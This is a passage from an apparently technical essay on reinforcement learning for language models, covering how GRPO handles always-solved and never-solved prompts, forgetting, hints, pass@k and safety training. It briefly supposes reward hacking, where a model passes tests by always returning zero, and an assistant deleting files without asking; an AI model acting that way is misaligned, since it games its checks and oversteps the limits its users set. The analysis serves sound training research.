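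The correction depends on how often the trainer returns to the prompt. Suppose that updates from other prompts lower its log-odds by the same amount at every step, and that its own updates follow the one-parameter model with groups of eight. Its pass rate settles where the two effects balance. If it settles at 0.99 with a visit every 50 steps, less frequent visits give these results:

| Steps between visits | Pass rate at which the prompt settles |
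|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 |
| 225 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.90 |
| 900 | 0.50 |
| More than 900 | None: the pass rate keeps falling |

The calculation leaves out swings between visits, and real drift is unlikely to be constant. But it does show that the correction has a limit, because the average update is largest at a pass rate of 0.5 and a prompt that has fallen well below that may not recover.

Some training systems stop testing the model on prompts it has solved. ReNCE permanently removes prompts with high pass rates, so it can't detect a later failure on them. A method that selects prompts from past results, such as MoPPS, may leave a solved prompt out for a long time because its recorded pass rate is still high. A run that goes through the dataset only once can't detect later failures either. With 123,000 prompts and batches of 256, one pass takes about 480 steps, and a prompt that the model solves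 at step 50 does not come up again.

There is still a good argument for skipping solved prompts. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, found that prompts which give no signal in one epoch usually give none in the next few. Their method, GRESO, therefore skips such prompts before generating rollouts, but only with a certain probability, so a prompt can still return. Whether that is enough depends on how many solved prompts the model later forgets how to solve.

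### How much does the model forget?

Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, measured how much accuracy on solved prompts falls after a single training step. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. The share of prompts with 16 correct answers rose to about a quarter of the batch. When the updated model answered those prompts again, its average accuracy was only about 95%. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to drift caused by the other prompts.

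Much of that drop could be due to chance. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.9 passes 16 times in a row 19% of the time, and it will probably do worse on the next 16 attempts even if the model stays the same. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an unchanged model would average 94.4% in a second round on prompts that had just passed all 16 attempts. The pass rates in this experiment cluster near 0 and 1, which would raise the figure, perhaps to 96% or 97%. To separate drift from chance, the experiment would need a second round of rollouts from the model before the update.

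The most detailed study of forgetting during this kind of training is by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. They call a prompt mastered if all its rollouts pass, and they use the term correct-set turnover for the movement of prompts into and out of the mastered set. Their measure of what the model keeps is

retention = number of prompts mastered at both steps / number mastered at the earlier step

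If a model has mastered 100 prompts at step 100 and 80 of these are still mastered at step 150, retention is 80%, regardless of how many new prompts it has mastered in between. The average score can stay level while the model loses old solutions, if it gains as many new ones.

Qin and colleagues found both right and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 logged reviews (21%) of previously mastered prompts. The same prompt can be counted more than once, because prompts that failed a review were reviewed again. The run used their own method, ReMind, which trains on the failures it finds, so the share might be higher in an ordinary GRPO run. But even if the model's pass rate on a prompt stays at 0.97, 22% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one wrong answer by chance, so the log alone doesn't prove that the model forgot anything.

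Their delay experiment is better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, Qin and colleagues took a set of mastered prompts and either began reviewing them at once or waited 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They then compared, at the same training step, how many prompts still passed all 16 rollouts. More did with early review, and the gap at the end of the wait grew with the delay. Because both arms used the same prompts, lucky selection can't explain the gap. In the 20-step comparison, retention on the delayed prompts improved once reviews began, so at least some of the loss was reversible.

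The losses varied with problem difficulty. Qin and colleagues tested 700 validation problems with 64 rollouts each, before and after training. On the 87 problems the original model solved more than 90% of the time, average accuracy barely changed under GRPO, from 98.1% to 97.8%. ReMind's advantage over GRPO was largest, at 6 to 7 points, on problems the original model solved 30% to 70% of the time. This suggests that recently or partly learned solutions need more protection than those the model had from the start.

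### A queue for reviewing solved prompts

ReMind keeps a queue of mastered prompts and works as follows:

1. When all eight rollouts for a new prompt pass, add the prompt to the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth step, fill a tenth of the batch from the front of the queue instead of with new prompts.
3. Generate fresh rollouts for the whole batch and make the usual update.
4. Drop a reviewed prompt from the queue if all its rollouts pass, and send it to the back if any fail.

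Reviews make up about 2% of all the prompts in training and replace new ones, so the number of rollouts per step stays the same. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25% |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered prompts | 62.40% |
| GRPO, reviewing random earlier prompts | 62.92% |
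| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06% |
| DAPO | 61.02% |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46% |

ReMind gained 3.81 points over GRPO and 3.44 over DAPO. It also added 1.54 points to VCRL, a method that selects prompts by reward variance, and 3.21 points to GRPO on six video benchmarks. Reviewing took 3% of the total running time.

Whether remembering old solutions produced these gains is less clear. Reviewing random earlier prompts, solved or not, gave 2.67 of the 3.81 points, slightly more than reviewing random mastered ones. The amount of review also mattered little, with scores of 62.98% at 1% review, 63.19% at 4% and 62.83% at 10%. Few reviews could teach the model anything. In a second log, 434 of 1,975 reviews contained a failure, about 0.4% of all the groups in the run.

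An unusually weak GRPO run could explain part of this pattern. Qin and colleagues repeated the ReMind run three times and got an average of about 64.2% each time, but they report only one GRPO run. GRPO still scored lower on the validation problems after a second epoch, which revisited every prompt, than ReMind did after one (49.7% against 53.9%). This gives ReMind some support, though several GRPO runs would make the comparison more convincing.

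A prompt that passes one review doesn't always stay solved. Among prompts that had left the queue by step 200, 11.5% later failed at least one of 16 rollouts in the ReMind run, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts in the GRPO run. If all prompts in a run had the same pass rate, it would be 0.992 for ReMind and 0.990 for GRPO, a very small difference. The comparison slightly favours ReMind because its model had just passed these prompts. Sending such prompts back for more reviews within the same 2% budget did not help (the average score was 63.78%). Most of them were stable, so the extra reviews probably displaced more useful ones.

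This kind of queue relies on a correct grader. If the grader accepts a wrong answer every time, the prompt counts as mastered. If the model later gives a correct answer and the grader rejects it, the model appears to have forgotten the prompt, and ReMind would train it to return to the wrong answer.

### Other ways to keep solved prompts solved

*MiMo* (2025) describes a simpler form of review, which Xiaomi used for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team used dynamic sampling, and as the model improved, more and more rollouts went to prompts that the filter then discarded. Deleting the solved problems would have saved those rollouts, but it made the updates unstable in preliminary tests. The team instead moved solved problems to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%. Problems the model still solves every time add nothing to the update, but those it has started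 to fail return to training. *MiMo* doesn't measure the instability or the pool's effect on accuracy, so the evidence comes from practical experience rather than a controlled test.

Liao and colleagues' method, MCPO, is meant to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. For prompts with 16 correct answers, it adds a penalty when an update changes the probability of a token in those answers by more than about 1%. The penalty can affect only the second of the two updates that the software makes from each batch, because the model has not changed since sampling when the first update is computed.

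MCPO also gives more weight to prompts that the model solves more than half the time. GRPO's multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0 as the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 1, but MCPO keeps it at 0.5 for every mixed group in this range. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the two changes had very different effects on average accuracy over three mathematics competitions:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 51.7% |
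| Extra weight only | 52.1% |
| Penalty only | 54.7% |
| Both (MCPO) | 54.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the penalty, which supports the idea that protecting solved prompts helps. But two of the three competitions have only 30 problems each, so it would take repeated runs to confirm the three-point gain.

Another approach is to learn from silent groups directly. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that silent groups made up 30% to 99% of each batch in their runs. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives every token in an all-correct group a positive advantage in proportion to its entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty at that point. Tokens in all-wrong groups get negative advantages. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for an 8-billion-parameter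 one.

For a prompt with a pass rate of exactly 1, though, this signal should average to almost zero in the first update after sampling, because the entropy at each position depends only on the tokens before it, and the score vectors for the possible next tokens average to zero. The small remainder is a side effect of dividing by answer length. This is a calculation from the published formula. But a model can by chance pass all eight attempts at a prompt whose true pass rate is 0.95, and reinforcing those answers does raise the pass rate.

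Le and colleagues tested the parts of RL-ZVP separately on three benchmarks with the smaller model. Accuracy was 49.9% with the full method, 47.3% without the all-correct groups and 46.8% with GRPO, so the all-correct groups seem to contribute. When every token had the same advantage, accuracy was 46.9%. If the calculation is right, the benefit of all-correct groups comes from prompts that are not quite solved, or from the later updates in each batch, where the averages no longer cancel.

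Two related methods try to get a signal from solved prompts. *Miner*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, uses the model's uncertainty as a reward when every rollout is correct. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust its sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A higher temperature can make the model fail on a prompt it had solved, but the model then trains on mistakes it would rarely make at the normal temperature.

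Qin and colleagues ran two of these methods in their own setup. MCPO averaged 61.3% and RL-ZVP 61.9%, both above GRPO's 60.3% but below ReMind's 64.1%. Settings that suit one model and dataset may not suit another, so this ranking is tentative.

*Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that rare failures on easy prompts are valuable in themselves. Its method trains the model on just two prompts, a hard one that it solves about once in eight attempts and an easy one that it fails about once in eight. GRPO gives rare results the largest advantages, so each update strongly reinforces the success on the hard prompt and strongly discourages the failure on the easy one. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 22.2% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 16.8% after GRPO training on the two prompts with the highest historical variance.

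This result is weak evidence for the pairing. The untrained model already reached 21.5%, and plain GRPO on the same easy and hard pair reached only 16.3%. Pang and colleagues credit the difference to their modified version of GRPO, which penalizes wrong answers by an adjustable amount before calculating advantages. But their own formulas show that dividing by the standard deviation cancels that amount almost exactly, leaving ordinary GRPO advantages. The gap between the two runs is therefore more likely due to chance or some other difference in the software.

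### Ranking students or checking mastery

Test builders have argued since the 1960s about whether to keep items that everybody passes. The usual advice, to drop them, suits a norm-referenced test, which compares each student with others. A criterion-referenced test instead compares a student with a defined body of knowledge or skill. The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the distinction in 1963. James Popham, an early advocate of criterion-referenced testing, tells its history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), an article for educators.

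During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews to pick the best candidates for a few places. Glaser later worked on teaching materials that their designers revised until nearly every student succeeded. Scores then bunched near the maximum, so comparing students became pointless. A test judged by how well it ranked students therefore looked worse as the teaching improved.

Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that a test of mastery should show what a student can do, regardless of how other students perform, so scores don't need to differ. Statistics that rely on differences between scores, including an item's correlation with the total score, can make a good test look bad after successful teaching. An item that everybody passes should stay if it represents part of what the students were supposed to learn.

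Popham's example of a spelling test shows the drawback of dropping such items. Suppose the year's teaching covers 250 difficult words, and one student can spell 225 of them, or 90%. If every student can spell the same 200 words, a test builder who wants to rank the students drops those and keeps the other 50. The same student now gets 25 out of 50. The new test separates students better, but its score of 50% understates how many of the year's words the student can spell.

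When a trainer keeps only prompts that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, the pass rate in each batch stays in the middle range whether the model has mastered a tenth of the material or nine tenths. To measure how much the model has mastered, the trainer must test it on a sample of all the material, including prompts it has always passed.

Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, objected that Popham and Husek's position relies too much on results from one sample. Students in a particular class may all get the same result on an item, but results must vary in the population the test is designed for. In training, the corresponding population could be all the model's checkpoints. A prompt that the model learned to solve halfway through would then count as a good item, because earlier checkpoints failed it, while one that even the untrained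 model always solved would not.

Woodson's rule is a sensible way to choose which prompts to review, since Qin and colleagues found little loss on problems that the original model nearly always solved. Using it to choose prompts for a final test is riskier, because training can introduce a failure that no earlier checkpoint had, and a test without the always-solved prompts would miss it.

Popham and Husek's argument is about testing, so it requires a test sample that isn't filtered by pass rate, but it doesn't require a trainer to spend many updates on solved prompts. Testing can take little compute if the trainer wants the average over a topic, because one rollout on each of 200 prompts covers far more of the topic than ten rollouts on each of 20. With 200 single rollouts, a model with a 99% pass rate would fail about two, and one that had fallen to 95% would fail about ten. The trainer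 could then return the affected topic to training and generate full groups for its prompts.

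## What happens to prompts the model almost never solves?

When all eight rollouts for a prompt fail, GRPO has nothing to compare, just as when all eight pass. But eight failures are harder to interpret, because they fit three situations. The model may solve the prompt about once in a hundred attempts. It may need a hint to solve it at all. Or no honest answer can earn the reward, because the question has no solution or the answer key is wrong. (A group of eight unsafe answers is silent for the same reason.)

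Extra rollouts can pick out the rarely solved prompts. The chance of at least one pass in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight failures in a row are weak evidence that the model almost never solves a prompt, since a prompt with a pass rate of 0.31 fails eight times in a row 5% of the time. For 256 failures in a row, the pass rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 0.012. Larger groups don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed per success, though. At a pass rate of 0.01, 256 rollouts contain 2.6 passes on average, whether they form one group or 32 groups of eight.

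A length limit can also make a prompt look hopeless, because cut-off answers count as failures. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) therefore allowed rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens before calling a problem hard. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, by contrast, the limit mattered little. Raising it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of cut-off answers from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard prompts changed no more than it did between two measurements with the same limit.

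### Counting rare successes

To measure rare successes, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. With n recorded attempts, of which c pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)

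If 2 of 16 attempts pass, this gives 77% for pass@8. Putting the measured rate of 2/16 into the first formula gives 66%, and that method underestimates pass@8 on average.

Pass@k and average accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@128. A model that solves each problem in 5% of attempts scores 5% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@128.

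Given enough attempts, a model occasionally solves many of the prompts that seem hopeless. *Reinforce-Ada* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct in 26.5% of its attempts at a set of training problems but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck. Answers to AIME problems, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses from that range have a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts.

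### Why one success may not be enough

A single pass among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Progress is still slow, because such groups are rare and each update raises a low pass rate only slightly. Suppose a prompt's pass rate starts at 1%, follows the one-parameter model and rises only through updates on that prompt, in groups of eight. On average, about 85% of the visits needed to reach 50% are spent getting from 1% to 10%. Training on other prompts could reduce the number of visits needed, but only if what the model learns from them carries over to this one.

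A rare success may also be a poor example to learn from, because the model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning and GRPO reinforces every step. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem that asks for the volume of a region in which no coordinate is negative. The model described the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, multiplied it by one eighth without explanation and got 32, the correct volume.

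### Prompts that earn rewards but don't improve

Chen and colleagues studied hard prompts, which the model solves less than 10% of the time before training. They called a hard prompt unlearnable if at least one rollout earned a reward during training but the pass rate was still below 10% at the end. They trained each model three times:

| Result for hard prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
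|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in all three runs | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable in all three runs | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No reward in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of each model's hard prompts. They don't add up to 100 because the three runs disagreed about the rest.

A shortage of correct answers did not explain why the model failed to learn from some prompts. Chen and colleagues stored correct rollouts and reused them so that every group had exactly one pass and seven failures, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with groups of 64, didn't help much. Neither did removing the KL penalty or allowing larger changes in token probabilities.

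Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients of different prompts, using only correct rollouts. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Easy prompts had very similar gradients, while the gradients of unlearnable prompts differed from those of the other groups and from each other. They conclude that the model represents the unlearnable problems in a flawed way, so practice on other problems does not transfer to them.

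*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* repeated the work with five new training runs and found a less extreme pattern. Over 100 steps, the average reward rose by 4.2 percentage points on the supposedly unlearnable prompts, compared with 11.2 on the learnable ones and 38.0 on the easy ones. The study kept the original labels and trained new models, so the gap isn't simply a result of sorting prompts by how they turned out.

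The gradient evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. In the first comparison, gradients of easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to each other as those of unlearnable prompts. But the unlearnable prompts had a median of only 8 correct rollouts each, compared with 65 for the easy ones, and a gradient averaged over fewer rollouts is noisier, which lowers its similarity to other gradients. When the researchers used 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many, and these were probably the easier ones, so the ratio for the full set remains uncertain.

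A lower initial pass rate could explain part of the slow progress, even if the model's representations have no flaw. In the one-parameter model with groups of eight, a prompt's pass rate rises 3.4 times as fast at 10% as at 5%. Comparing learnable and unlearnable prompts with the same initial pass rate would show how much of the gap in progress remains.

### Training on easy prompts can hold back hard ones

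A model's updates on one problem can make its correct answers to another less likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. For a small step, an update on answer A changes the log-probability of answer B by

step size × advantage of A × dot product of the two score vectors

If A passes and the dot product is negative, B becomes less likely even if it is a correct answer to its own problem.

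To see how often this happens, they saved the untrained model's answers to the training problems and tracked the probabilities of those answers during GRPO training. The correct answers became steadily less likely. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose throughout, but pass@256 fell below the untrained model's level after about 300 steps. On the Minerva benchmark, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%.

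One cause was that the model shifted from writing code to reasoning in words. Qwen2.5-Math can solve problems either way, but reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so training reinforced it. On Minerva, the untrained model had done better with code, and the model lost some of those solutions as it stopped using code.

Sampling makes this worse because an answer's expected contribution to the update is proportional to its probability, so a common correct answer gets far more reinforcement than a rare one. Interference from common solutions can then make the rare answer even less likely, until it no longer appears in a group of eight samples.

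*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* proposes a remedy called SELF, which trains only on problems that the model fails when it always picks its most likely next token. SELF also penalizes the model for making the untrained model's answers less likely. It raised Minerva pass@256 to 71.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with an accuracy of 30.4%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 reached 68.8%, above GRPO's 65.1% but below the untrained model's 70.7%. SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so these results don't show how much the choice of problems contributed.

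Training doesn't always lower pass@k. In *Reinforce-Ada*'s experiments, every trained model, including the one trained with GRPO, scored higher than the untrained model across the range of k. The training problems were fairly hard, which may have helped.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also finds that reinforcement learning mainly improves what a model can already do. Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" to mean a model's tendency to rely on what it learned first, in this case during pretraining. They found that a linear approximation around the starting model reproduced four models trained by reinforcement learning almost exactly, but failed badly for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reuses features the model already has, which may not be enough for hard problems.

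Their runs on easy and hard subsets of MATH gave these pass@128 scores after 512 steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems raised the score slightly on two of the three benchmarks, while the other runs lowered it on all three. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard run to 2,048 steps, pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had never solved. But overall pass@128 fell because the model was forgetting easier problems, so a trainer who concentrates on hard prompts still needs to keep training on problems the model already solves.

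Mixing easy problems into the batch does not necessarily help with the hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Mixing in problems with a pass rate of about 60% gave worse results. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, but training on the hard problem alone was still quicker.

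### More attempts at hard prompts

The simplest remedy is to generate more rollouts for prompts the model rarely solves, which leaves the prompt and the model's starting point unchanged. *Reinforce-Ada* describes two ways to do this. The first estimates each prompt's pass rate, p, from past results and makes the number of rollouts proportional to 1/√p. The second keeps sampling until it has enough passes and failures or reaches a limit (32 rollouts in the experiments). It then selects four rollouts for the update, two passes and two failures if possible.

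At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of four rollouts contains at least one pass 4% of the time, and a group of 32 does 28% of the time. The method also divides the update by the measured pass rate, which moves the objective towards log p, where p is the pass rate.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the version that collects both passes and failures reached 47.6% average accuracy, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four and 47.3% for GRPO with groups of 16. Each step of this version took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with groups of four. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6% and steps took 1.6 times as long.

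These experiments provide little evidence about the hardest prompts, because *Reinforce-Ada* removed every problem that the untrained model failed 16 times in a row. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 has an 85% chance of being removed. More sampling can't help if the true pass rate is zero. Even when sampling finds correct answers, the model may not learn from them, as Chen and colleagues' test with groups of 64 shows.

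### Hints

A trainer can make a prompt easier by adding a hint, usually a prefix of a known solution that the model has to continue. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that the pass rate rises almost steadily with the length of the prefix, so a trainer can choose a length at which the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. In item response theory terms, the hint lowers the difficulty of the item itself, whereas an adaptive test has to select a different item.

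Methods differ in when they give the hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the solution a piece at a time after all unaided attempts have failed. It keeps a hinted answer only if that answer earns more reward than every unaided one. *POPE* trains on each hard problem both with and without a short prefix and instructs the model to build on the prefix.

Passing with a hint is useful only if the model later passes without one. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, object that ordinary training on hinted prompts raises the hinted pass rate, which is a different objective. Their correction multiplies each rollout's advantage by a weight:

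weight = probability of the rollout without the hint / probability with the hint

A success that depended heavily on the hint therefore gets little weight. If the pass rate is 1% without the hint and 50% with it, Agrawal and colleagues' formulas give an average weight of 0.02 for passes and 1.98 for failures.

An exact correction would remove most of the hint's benefit, because the average update would equal the plain policy gradient for the original prompt, which is close to zero when the model almost never solves it. This follows from the paper's formulas because the score vectors of the model's unhinted rollouts average to zero. In practice, the method applies the weight to each token separately, an approximation that probably leaves successes with much more credit than an exact correction would.

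They tested the method on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times in a row. The table gives averages over three runs for each trained model. All tests are without hints.

| Training | Hard training problems, pass@16 | Three benchmarks, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| POPE, as reimplemented | 13.2% | 30.3% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 14.8% | 31.7% |

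The untrained model solved 4.7% of the problems in 16 new attempts, so some problems with 64 failures were still solvable. Hints roughly doubled GRPO's score on these problems, but the trained model still failed all 16 attempts on about 85% of them.

Results for smaller models come from single runs. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' method solved the hard training problems in 1.3% of attempts, barely more than the 1.0% with GRPO and well below the 6.1% with POPE. Yet it scored higher on the benchmarks than the model trained with POPE, at 25.2% against 24.0%. That advantage can't have come mainly from learning to solve the hard training problems, which fits the calculation that the correction removes much of the credit for hinted successes. Hints can also lower benchmark scores, since some methods without the correction scored below plain GRPO.

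### Worked examples and partial credit

Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions before reinforcement learning can teach a model answers it would never produce on its own, but the evidence for hard prompts is discouraging. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 800 correct solutions from a larger model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. Pass rates rose on the easy and learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones remained difficult to learn. Qu and colleagues found that imitating solutions often limited the gains from later reinforcement learning.

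Much longer preparation may work better. Chen and colleagues compared a Llama model with two versions that had trained on another 20 billion tokens before any reinforcement learning. In both versions, the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of other problems than in the original model. The researchers did not then train these models with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the hard problems had become easier to learn.

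In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote problems similar to the unlearnable ones and split each unlearnable problem into subproblems, and the model trained on these together with the originals. The model learned the subproblems more easily than the ordinary learnable prompts but hardly improved on the original problems. Training on the easier prompts first and adding the unlearnable ones later didn't help either.

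Partial credit changes the reward but keeps the prompt, the starting point and the sampling the same. A program that passes three of ten tests could earn 0.3 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models can learn to solve problems they never solve at first, if a fine-grained reward is possible.

Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit, just as it amplifies a length penalty. If one program passes three tests and the other seven pass one each, the best program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same advantage it would get if it alone had solved the problem. This is useful if passing more tests means being closer to a solution. But if a program can pass the extra tests by always returning zero, GRPO reinforces that trick just as strongly.

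### What the item curve leaves open

Item response theory correctly predicts that a prompt far above the model's ability gives little information about that ability. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gives only 4% of the information given by one with a pass rate of 0.5, so measuring ability equally well takes 25 times as many responses, and an adaptive test would skip the prompt.

The item curve also shows how much ability must rise to reach a higher pass rate. Lifting the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes a rise of 4.6 units if the discrimination is 1, and 2.3 units if it is 2. But the curve doesn't show whether instruction can produce that rise. One prompt may require a theorem that the model has never been trained on, while another requires a long calculation in which it nearly always makes a mistake. Both can have the same difficulty and discrimination, though a hint that states the theorem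 might make only the first one solvable.

To find out whether a prompt the model almost never solves is worth training on, the trainer has to show the model some or all of the solution and measure the pass rate again. A prompt that the model solves after seeing a fifth of the solution is a better candidate for training than one that needs four fifths. If the model still fails after seeing the whole solution, that suggests the grader is faulty or the model can't use the help. On a set of hard MATH problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that the average pass rate rose from 9% without a hint to 79% with the complete solution. A person checking answer keys should start with the problems the model still fails.

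## What does this mean for training intended behaviour?

A model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 60% to 80% has improved, although it still fails one problem in five. A model often has to follow rules about behaviour much more reliably than that. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's files must ask before it deletes anything, and it has 10,000 occasions to delete something each day. If it follows the rule 99% of the time, it deletes files without asking 100 times a day. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten such deletions a day, so the company may need a rate far below that.

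At such rates, nearly every group has identical results and provides no training signal. With groups of eight and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about one group in 125 has mixed results. A band filter that keeps only groups with pass rates from 0.25 to 0.75 requires at least two failures in a group, which happens about once in 36,000 groups. The filter therefore discards more than 99% of the groups that could have changed the model.

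### Rare failures are expensive to remove

The one-parameter model shows how progress slows as failures become rare. Let q be the failure rate. When q is well below 1/G, almost every mixed group contains exactly one failure, which gives the following approximations:

- A group is mixed with probability Gq.
- The GRPO multiplier of a mixed group is √(G − 1)/G.
- The average update per group is therefore q√(G − 1).
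- A small rise in the log-odds of passing lowers q by q times that rise.

With a step size of η, each rollout lowers q by about cq², where c = η√(G − 1)/G. If the failure rate starts at q₀, then after N rollouts it is

q ≈ 1 / (1/q₀ + cN)

For large N this is close to 1/(cN), so the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts. The table uses groups of eight and a step size of 0.1.

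| Reduction in failure rate | Rollouts needed | Failures among those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 27,000 | 70 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 270,000 | 70 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 2.7 million | 70 |

The model has to learn from about 70 failures for each tenfold reduction in its failure rate, and after each reduction failures are ten times as hard to find. A larger step size lowers every number in the table, but the numbers still increase tenfold from row to row.

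Dynamic sampling makes each update much more effective, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 514,000 rollouts to fill a batch of 512 mixed groups. Progress per rollout is therefore the same as in plain GRPO.

This is an idealized calculation, not a published result. It leaves out what a model learns from other prompts, which could make failures disappear faster or bring them back. It also assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. An average of 1 in 1,000 can arise in very different ways:

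| How the failures are spread | Share of groups of 8 that are mixed |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | 0.8% |
| One prompt in 100 fails 10% of the time | 0.57% |
| One prompt in 1,000 always fails | 0% |

In the second case, selecting prompts can help a lot, because a trainer who knows which prompts are at risk and generates rollouts only for those will see failures 100 times as often. In the third case, extra rollouts are useless, because the prompts that fail never give a mixed group.

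### Safety training with GRPO

Prompts that always fail are common in safety training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful requests, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. In half of the groups of eight attempts, every answer was unsafe. If every prompt had the same pass rate, that rate would be only 8%. More likely, the pass rates differ widely and many are close to zero.

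On the hardest prompts, unsafe answers remained common and also became more varied in meaning as training went on. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, which still acts on silent groups, as the KL penalty does, and favours variety whether or not the answers are safe. They prove that if all the answers within reach are unsafe, the best response to these two terms is to make each answer's probability proportional to

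(reference probability)^α, where α = KL weight / (KL weight + entropy weight)

With equal weights, α is one half. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then end up at 0.75 and 0.25.

The theorem explains the growing variety better than it explains why the unsafe answers persist, because it assumes that the model has no chance of giving a safe answer. If the model also had a safe answer with a probability of 0.001, taken from the 0.9, the same formula would raise that probability to about 0.024, and mixed groups would become more common.

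Their method, Beacon, adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a given safe answer to each harmful prompt, so the model has a safe example to learn from even when every rollout in a group is unsafe. These safe answers come from ThinkSafe, an earlier method that uses only supervised fine-tuning. Beacon also drops the quarter of each group's rollouts with the least contrast in advantage. On harmless prompts, it rewards usefulness as well as safety and applies a KL penalty. The table gives the average of four error rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks and refusals of safe requests on a fourth, XSTest.

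| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
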